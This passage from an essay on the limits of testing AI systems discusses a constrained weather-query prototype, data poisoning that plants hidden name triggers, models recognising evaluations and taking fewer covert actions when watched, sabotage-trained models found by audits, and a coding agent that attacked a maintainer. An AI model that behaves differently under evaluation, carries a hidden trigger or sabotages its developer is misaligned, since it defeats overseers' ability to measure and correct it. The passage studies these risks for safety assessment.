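A developer can supply part of the missing ODD by giving the model a narrower task. *ChatMET* (Warnier, 2025) describes a prototype that answers questions about past weather, such as which turbulence warnings covered the Bordeaux airspace yesterday. When the project put such questions directly to general-purpose models, they often invented plausible weather reports. In the prototype, the model only translates the question into a structured request specifying the data type, area, start and end times, and a filter. Conventional software then runs the request on an archive of up to ten years of validated data.

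The domain of possible requests can be defined on one page. With 10 types of report, 50 areas and 3,650 days, for example, there would be about 1.8 million one-day requests, and ordinary code could reject anything else. Developers can measure coverage over these fields, or over pairs of them, as they did for VerticalCAS.

Users still ask their questions in open text, and the model may translate "yesterday" into the wrong date. The user then receives real weather data for another day, which is harder to spot than a made-up report. Warnier writes that the design effectively eliminates invented data, which is fair for the values retrieved from the archive, but the model also words the final answer and could misstate those values. A developer could test the translation by fixing a set of archive requests, collecting many phrasings of each from different users, and checking that the model translates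 every phrasing into the right request. Showing the request beside the answer would let users catch some of the remaining errors.

ChatMET is a proof of concept for post-flight analysis, and restricting it to a list of valid requests removes most of the model's generality. Ryan describes a cockpit assistant, a finalist in an EASA competition in September, that is meant to help crews compare options and identify uncertainty. That job would be much harder to reduce to such a list.

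### What inspecting the data can miss

Being able to inspect the training data would not solve this problem, because data on one subject can change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour et al., 2026) extends an earlier finding that fine-tuning GPT-4o on deliberately insecure code led it to give malicious responses to unrelated prompts. Counting what the code examples covered would not show which other prompts to test.

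Screening data for harmful content also has limits, because a pass shows only that the screen did not detect the kinds of content it was built to detect. An adversary who can test data against the screen as often as they like can keep rewriting rejected data until a version passes, and that version may still misalign a model trained on it.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (November 2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can make poisoned data more effective. In one harmless demonstration, they fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the model that had been told to answer in German. The lists contained no German, and the fine-tuned model never answered in German. After they added 100,000 ordinary lists to the training data, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt contained a name that had appeared in all the poisoned examples, and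 never otherwise.

They propose that training does little to connect the behaviour with the name because the name and the task always occur together in the poisoned examples. Clean examples of the same task without the name provide the contrast. The language models were small, and the effect was strongest when the clean data closely resembled the poisoned data. But a simple image classifier also showed the effect, so developers of camera functions can't dismiss it as peculiar to language models.

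This is a problem for anyone who approves data one delivery at a time, because two data sets that are harmless separately can be harmful when combined. Developers often fill empty bins by adding ordinary examples in the same format, which is roughly what strengthened the effect. The developer has to repeat the behavioural tests on a model trained on the final mixture, and even those tests will miss a hidden trigger unless a test input contains it.

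### When a model recognises the test

A failure rate measured in testing applies in operation only if the function responds to matching inputs in the same way in both. A VerticalCAS network cannot distinguish a test from a flight using its three inputs, but language models often can distinguish tests from real use. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. The best model rated a random test as more likely to be a test than a random real case 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

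Models can behave differently when they recognise an evaluation. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when they were aware of being evaluated than when they were not. Stronger models have since replaced the ones in both studies. Clarke and colleagues provide more recent evidence that a cue can change a model's behaviour. After fine-tuning on a mixture of data, one model gave misaligned answers 15.7% of the time under a special system prompt, while its rate under an ordinary prompt stayed close to that of the original model.

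A test set can match operation on every listed parameter, such as topic, length and language, and still contain signs that it is a test. The scenario may be too tidy, or the temptation too convenient. Such a sign is an unlisted variable that is present throughout the test set and absent throughout operation, so collecting more tests of the same sort won't fix the problem.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the tasks it classifies as real use and in none of those it classifies as tests, and that it classifies 99% of tests correctly. In a run of 30,000 tests, it would classify about 300 as real use and misbehave in about three of them. The developer would estimate a failure rate of one in 10,000 tasks, although the rate in operation is one in 100.

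Replaying recorded requests from real use removes many of the signs that a model is being tested. For an agent, this works only until its first action, because the evaluator then has to simulate the response to that action. Anthropic describes evaluations such as Petri, its automated test of model behaviour, as only proxies for real-world misalignment.

### Strategies that evaluators can't imagine

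Some people think that testing will become fundamentally inadequate as systems grow more capable. Evaluators write the scenarios or build the tools that write them, so the tests sample only strategies that the evaluators or their tools can generate. A club chess player can't write down the moves a grandmaster would use to win. Running more tests from the same list doesn't help, and the Good-Turing estimate is no use for a kind of behaviour that nobody would recognise. Milder versions of the problem already exist. The near collisions that Bak and Tran found came from sequences of advisories that nobody had written into a scenario, and the coding agent's attack on a maintainer was easy to describe only after it had happened.

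Others reply that a safety case doesn't have to list strategies if it has other kinds of evidence. The chess player can't foresee the winning moves but can limit the stakes of the game. Limits on access similarly prevent an agent without permission to publish from publishing an attack, whatever led it to try. Developers can list permissions and test each one, which restores a form of completeness that covers actions instead of inputs. However, useful agents need permissions, and even an agent that can only write text may persuade a person to act for it.

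Developers might find a problem through *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model, without having to guess the prompt that triggers it. Wang and colleagues connect emergent misalignment to internal "persona features", and a monitor could check for such features on every prompt. But developers would have to validate the monitor on misbehaviour they already know about, as with the monitors for unfamiliar images.

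Audits can combine several kinds of evidence. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person working with an automated agent examine five models. The audit identified all three that had been trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the harmless ones. This is encouraging, but three successes out of three are compatible with a detection rate as low as 37%, and the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal their behaviour. People who doubt testing worry about models that do hide their behaviour, which would be much harder to catch.

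With *staged release*, the developer starts with a few users and low-stakes tasks, then widens access as evidence accumulates. The evidence includes failures in real use, so it matters less whether the system can recognise a test. Three thousand independent tasks without a failure would support an upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate for tasks of that kind. They would not show whether the system behaves differently once it has more access, so each stage needs limits that keep the harm tolerable even if the evidence from the previous stage is misleading.

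The reply is most convincing for a system like ChatMET, which is allowed only a few actions, none of them able to do much damage. For an agent with broad permissions, the evidence so far does not seem to me strong enough to answer the doubts about testing.
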